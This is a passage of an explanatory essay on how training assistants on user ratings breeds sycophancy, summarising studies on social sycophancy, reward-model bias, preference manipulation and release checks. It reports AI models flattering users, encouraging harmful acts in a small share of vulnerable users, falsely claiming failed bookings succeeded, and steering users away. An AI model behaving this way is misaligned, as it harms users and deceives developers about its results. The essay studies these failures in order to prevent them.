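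Sycophancy can involve contradicting the user. If the user with the angry sister says she thinks she behaved badly, an assistant that replies "No, you did what was right for you" contradicts her but tells her what she hopes to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They tested 11 models on posts from an online forum whose members had ruled that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases.

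Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people read about a conflict and a single AI reply, and answered as if they were the person in the story. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table compares people who got a sycophantic model with those who got a non-sycophantic one.

| Average answer | Conflict in a story | Own conflict |
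|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. It would therefore have scored better on ratings and continued use, even though it left people less inclined to reconcile. The experiments measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised, and some people in the second experiment may have been in the right.

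### How ratings can increase agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the condition under which training on a reward model makes an assistant agree more often with false beliefs. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting from the starting model. Training that fully optimizes this objective multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Agreement rises exactly when the average of exp(reward/τ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When τ is large, this amounts to comparing the two average rewards, but when τ is small, a few very highly rated answers can determine which average is higher.

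Suppose an assistant agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% earn 0 and 10% are charming enough to earn 3, so their average reward is 0.3. At τ = 2, training lowers agreement from 20% to 17%, but at τ = 0.5, it raises agreement to 58%. A developer who compared only the average rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

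Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with τ = 0.5, subtracting about 0.86 from the reward of each such answer keeps agreement at 20%. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect these answers, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training.

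The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

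One conjecture is that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. Users who press thumbs up are always rating answers to their own questions. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

### How much of the problem comes from ratings

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a bias toward agreeable answers in three large collections of human choices, using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact.

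On false claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreeable answers varied widely between the collections. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers in their own chats, and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, where paid workers imagine that they wrote the requests. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. This pattern fits the conjecture about people rating replies to their own questions, but the collections also differ in topics, raters and instructions.

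Sycophancy can start before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training. Models trained only to imitate good answers already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. There was also far more imitation data than preference data, and the most sycophantic data sets were all imitation data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that even apparently neutral preference data can transmit sycophancy, depending on which model generated the data.

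These results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed collections of preferences, whereas OpenAI added a live rating signal to a model that already had other rewards. Dropping user ratings may not cure sycophancy, and even a small average bias in the ratings may be harmful.

The effect of an assistant's memory should be checked separately from the effect of its training, because a user profile alone can increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, with no further training, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

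### A model that learned which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains an assistant on thumbs up and thumbs down from users. The assistant was initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to a language model that played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the assistant on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

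Researchers built four situations in which they expected trouble. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, a booking tool failed without users seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had worked or to talk users out of the trip. In the third, users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying a cigarette, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, the model learned to endorse users' political views, however extreme.

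The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic, so that most rated good advice highly and only a small share rewarded encouragement to do harm. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged only them to do harm.

For example, suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 20 of whom can be won over by bad advice. Those 20 give a thumbs up to 90% of bad advice and 20% of good advice. The other 980 give a thumbs up to 10% of bad advice and 90% of good advice.

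| What the assistant does | Expected thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 882 + 4 = 886 |
| Gives everyone bad advice | 98 + 18 = 116 |
| Gives bad advice only to the 20 | 882 + 18 = 900 |

Harming the 20 earns the highest total. In an A/B test, the targeted version would look like a modest improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. This improved the model's results on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, using several sets of instructions. That often helped, but no version solved the problem. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to steer people away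 from booking, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were open to influence, the trained model scored the same as the original. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but doesn't measure how often that happens. The researchers designed the simulated users to give harmful answers good ratings, and they call the third situation unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in larger models from another family, but they didn't run a trial with real users.

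### When the assistant changes what people want

So far, the user's wishes have stayed the same while the assistant learned to get better ratings, but a conversation can also change those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that can alter the preferences people use to judge it.

In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100 now, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he would sincerely rate each further item at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that plans three steps ahead can expect −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from converting him.

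Planning less far ahead prevents this, since it brings no gain within one or two steps. But a short-sighted system will not avoid clickbait, which earns a good rating at once and loses the user's trust later. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight should therefore help users who regret a flattering answer a week later, but it may make things worse if months of flattery teach people to want more of it.

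Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count, and find a weakness in each.

| What the assistant should satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's judgment at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Her judgment at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the assistant influenced her |
| Her judgment at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
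| The judgments she would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping her to improve them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Her judgment at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | May allow the assistant to do almost nothing |
| Her judgment of the next step only | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the assistant can do |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
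| The best plan that no possible version of her would rank below doing nothing | May leave doing nothing as the only choice |

The usual form of RLHF resembles the second rule, because people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced them. In a small example from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people became surer that they had been right, then rated the model that had made them surer. The standard Cederborg and Oudeyer proposed, informed preferences, comes closest to the seventh rule.

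Carroll and colleagues do not rule out all influence by an assistant, since a good tutor changes what a pupil enjoys. They doubt that any one formula can separate welcome from unwelcome influence, and the same mathematical structure can describe either.

### What user feedback contains that models miss

User feedback can still be useful, because users know what they meant to ask and sometimes notice faults that a model misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by asking models to improve faulty answers, with and without a comment that pointed to the fault. The researchers had put the errors into one set of answers themselves, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect, and took the other set from real conversations.

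| Faulty answers | Model revising them | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | AI judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the cases where the model fixed the fault when given the user's comment and failed without it. A strong language model compared the two versions and often did not pick the one with the fix. A developer who relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user comments do not help.

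The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. In real conversations, "fixed" means that the revision dealt with the user's comment, even if the comment was wrong, and human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts. The study also covers only revisions of single answers, and a comment that improves one answer may not improve a model trained on thousands of such comments.

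### Learning from written comments without a score

Developers usually turn a comment into a number before training on it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both get a score of 0.8. Mixed, emotional or unsure comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", are even harder to score.

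Their method keeps the feedback as text. During training, the model takes a comment and a request as input and learns to produce the answer that received that comment. Afterwards, the developer puts a favourable comment before each new request, and the model gives the kind of answer that tends to earn it. In a second stage, the model's new answers receive comments and training continues.

On five sets of mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard method that used scores. In a separate comparison, comments written in the style of ordinary users gave 32.8%, and those in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%. A language model wrote all the comments, which the researchers assumed were honest.

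Keeping the words does not remove the bias towards flattery. The method aims for this distribution:

P(answer, given the request and praise) ∝ P(answer, given the request) × P(praise, given the request and answer)

If an assistant flatters users in 20% of its answers, and they praise 90% of flattering answers but only 50% of candid ones, asking for a praiseworthy answer raises the share of flattery from 20% to 31% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40)). Luo and colleagues found a similar effect with comments that praised brevity. The model's answers grew shorter from round to round and training became unstable until the researchers removed those comments.

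### When learning on the job helps

Kongsilp studied small models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most of the 127 runs took place in a simulated online shop. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell.

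Another judge was a separate model that read only the user's reaction. Its second version scored polite goodbyes as successes. When the assistant bought nothing for one simulated shopper, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction the maximum score. After the first night, three of the five models trained this way had almost stopped buying anything, and they never recovered.

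The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On the same recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five models scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they had only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp has not established that this caused the decline.

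Interpreting users' reactions more accurately cannot help when users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service task, customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking correctly. They thanked it sincerely and the judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. After learning from them, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. When the true outcome was used to decide which lessons to accept, it still fell to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, and the model improved at airline tasks but got worse at the others.

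Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons ended with much lower scores. This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Seven models whose judge read users' reactions learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less. All the users were simulated, and larger models may cope better.

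### Checks before and after an update

| When | Check | What failure looks like in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Score agreeing and correcting answers to the same false claims | Agreeing answers have the higher average, or fill the top few places |
| Before | Ask each question with the user right, wrong and neutral | Agreement rises even where the user is wrong |
| Before | Test all the changes together, with and without the ratings signal | Each change passes alone, but the combination flatters |
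| Before | Repeat the tests with memory or a user profile | Agreement rises only when the model has the profile |
| Before | Verify the outcome of a sample of conversations that ended in thanks | Many of the tasks had failed |
| Before | Read highly rated training conversations by type of user | Average ratings are good, but harmful answers cluster in one group |
| After | Compare ratings with verified outcomes each week | Thumbs up increase while success stays level or falls |
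| After | Ask users about the same answer weeks later | They rated it highly at the time and now regret following it |
| After | Keep some users on the old version, and ask both groups what they want from an assistant | Only the updated group moves towards wanting what the new version does |
| After | Measure success separately for each type of task | One common task improves and the others get worse |

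A random sample of conversations can miss a small group of users. If the assistant misleads 2% of users, a reviewer who reads one conversation from each of 100 users has a 13% chance of seeing none of those affected. With 300 users, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Reviewers also have to recognise the harm when they see it, and an automated judge failed to detect the subtler behaviour in Williams and colleagues' booking task. It makes sense to read extra conversations with people who seem lonely, dependent or undecided, and to use examples from the training data, since the behaviour may not appear in a standard test.

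Comparing the old and new versions shows whether the update changed what people want, but not whether the change was bad. For example, users of a good language tutor may come to want harder exercises. The developer can ask users whether they welcome the change and look at what they said they wanted before the update.

The developer should decide before the tests which results will block a release, and who can block it on judgment alone. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong, but favourable ratings outweighed their doubts. If a bad update is released, the developer should restore the earlier version and exclude the ratings collected in the meantime from the next round of training. One of Kongsilp's models learned from a single polite goodbye on its first night, kept retraining on its failures, and still scored zero 60 days later.
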